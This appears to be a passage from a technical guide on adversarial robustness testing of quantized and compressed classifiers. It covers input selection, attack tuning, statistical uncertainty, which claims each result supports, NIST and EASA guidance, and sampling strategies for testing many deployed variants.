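Choosing the test inputs is harder. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses only inputs that every system in the comparison gets right, so that existing mistakes don't count as successful attacks. That is sensible for comparing how well attacks transfer, but it leaves out inputs that a system gets wrong because of compression. Adding another system to the comparison can also change the set of inputs and therefore every system's score.

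A tester can report two figures. Adversarial accuracy over all inputs measures how well the deployed model performs under attack, including the errors caused by compression. The attack's success rate on inputs that both the compressed and uncompressed models classified correctly before the attack measures how effective the attack is.

Attack settings can favour one model as well. Costa and Pinto reused their 32-bit attack settings on the quantized versions because tuning separate ones would have taken more engineering work. This is reasonable for a transfer attack, since the attacker may be able to tune only on the original. For a direct attack, it gives the quantized model an unfair advantage. The tester should tune the attack on each model separately, with the same effort and on inputs that aren't part of the final test.

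A single trained network may not represent its compression method. *AERIAL* trained its networks from three random starting points and averaged the results for each of nine people before comparing methods. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark tests used a single seed and 300 samples and reported no confidence intervals, which makes small differences hard to distinguish from noise.

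The number of training runs a tester needs depends on the claim. A manufacturer that wants to know about one finished model can test just that model, and the main uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 54% accuracy, that uncertainty is about 3 percentage points either way. A researcher who claims that 8-bit quantization generally improves robustness needs several training runs, because testing one network on more inputs won't show how much the result varies between networks.

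### What each result lets a tester claim

Every attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Using the numbers from the worked example, a tester could write:

| Evidence | Sample sentence | Claim that it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack only | "At a budget of 8/255, the deployed 8-bit model classified 60% of 1,000 images correctly under PGD computed on a fake-quantized copy." | The model is safe from attackers who have the original. |
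| Transfer attack only | "The deployed model classified 65% of the images correctly when PGD was computed on its 32-bit original; attackers with the deployed weights may do better." | Quantization made the model robust. |
| Both attacks, combined for each input | "54% of the images stayed correct under both attacks, so worst-case accuracy on this test set is at most 54%." | At least 54% of images are safe from every attack. |

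Yu and colleagues say that developers commonly conclude that a compressed model is about as robust as the original if the two behave similarly on attack inputs made for the original. That test covers only the transfer attack, so it is not enough to support the conclusion.

Claiming that some share of inputs is definitely safe requires a proof about the arithmetic the deployed model uses, and the proof applies only to the inputs and attack budget for which it was carried out. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where possible, but warn that they often take too much computation even for modest networks.

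### Official guidance on the deployed version

In guidance published in March 2025, NIST warned that quantized models inherit the original model's vulnerabilities and add weaknesses of their own. It noted that researchers had studied these effects less thoroughly in generative models, and advised organizations that deploy quantized models to monitor their behaviour continuously.

Monitoring is useful but can't replace an attack test, since an error caused by an adversarial input may look like an ordinary mistake. NIST supports adversarial testing before release because such testing can make attacks too difficult for many attackers. It adds that organizations may need other protections because defences have theoretical limits.

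Aviation guidance separates the trained model from the deployed one more clearly. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists "learning process verification", "trained model implementation" and "inference model verification" as separate steps. The inference model is the version prepared to run on the target hardware, so checking only the training result would leave out inference model verification. But these steps concern verification in general, and a developer could check ordinary accuracy on the final hardware without testing any attacks.

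EASA has also begun turning the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates EASA's proposal to 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later extend to other areas of aviation.

### Testing every variant or only a sample

A company may ship hundreds of compressed versions of one model, and running all four attacks on each could take too long. The faster version of the Square attack would need 67.8 hours on the slowest microcontroller in *Breaking TinyML*, so testing 100 variants one after another at that speed would take about nine months.

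Testing a sample of variants takes less work than testing all of them, but it can miss unusual ones. If 5% of a company's variants have a serious weakness, a random sample of 20 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them. The company would need to test about 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Results for one variant can't safely be assumed to hold for all others at the same bit width. The backdoor that Dardini and colleagues prepared for one 8-bit method was far more effective under one 4-bit method than under two others, and the effectiveness of altered inputs could vary in the same way.

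A reasonable compromise is to replay saved attack inputs on every variant and run the full procedure only on a sample. Replaying is fast because the tester has already computed the attacks. On the same slow microcontroller, replaying 4,000 saved images (1,000 from each of four attacks) would take about 16 minutes.

The sample for full testing should cover every combination of compression method, bit width and runtime, plus any variant that gives unusual results in the replay. Every variant used where an error could injure someone should also get full testing. The company can report only how the other variants performed on the saved inputs, because a replay is a transfer attack and can miss a weakness that only one variant has.
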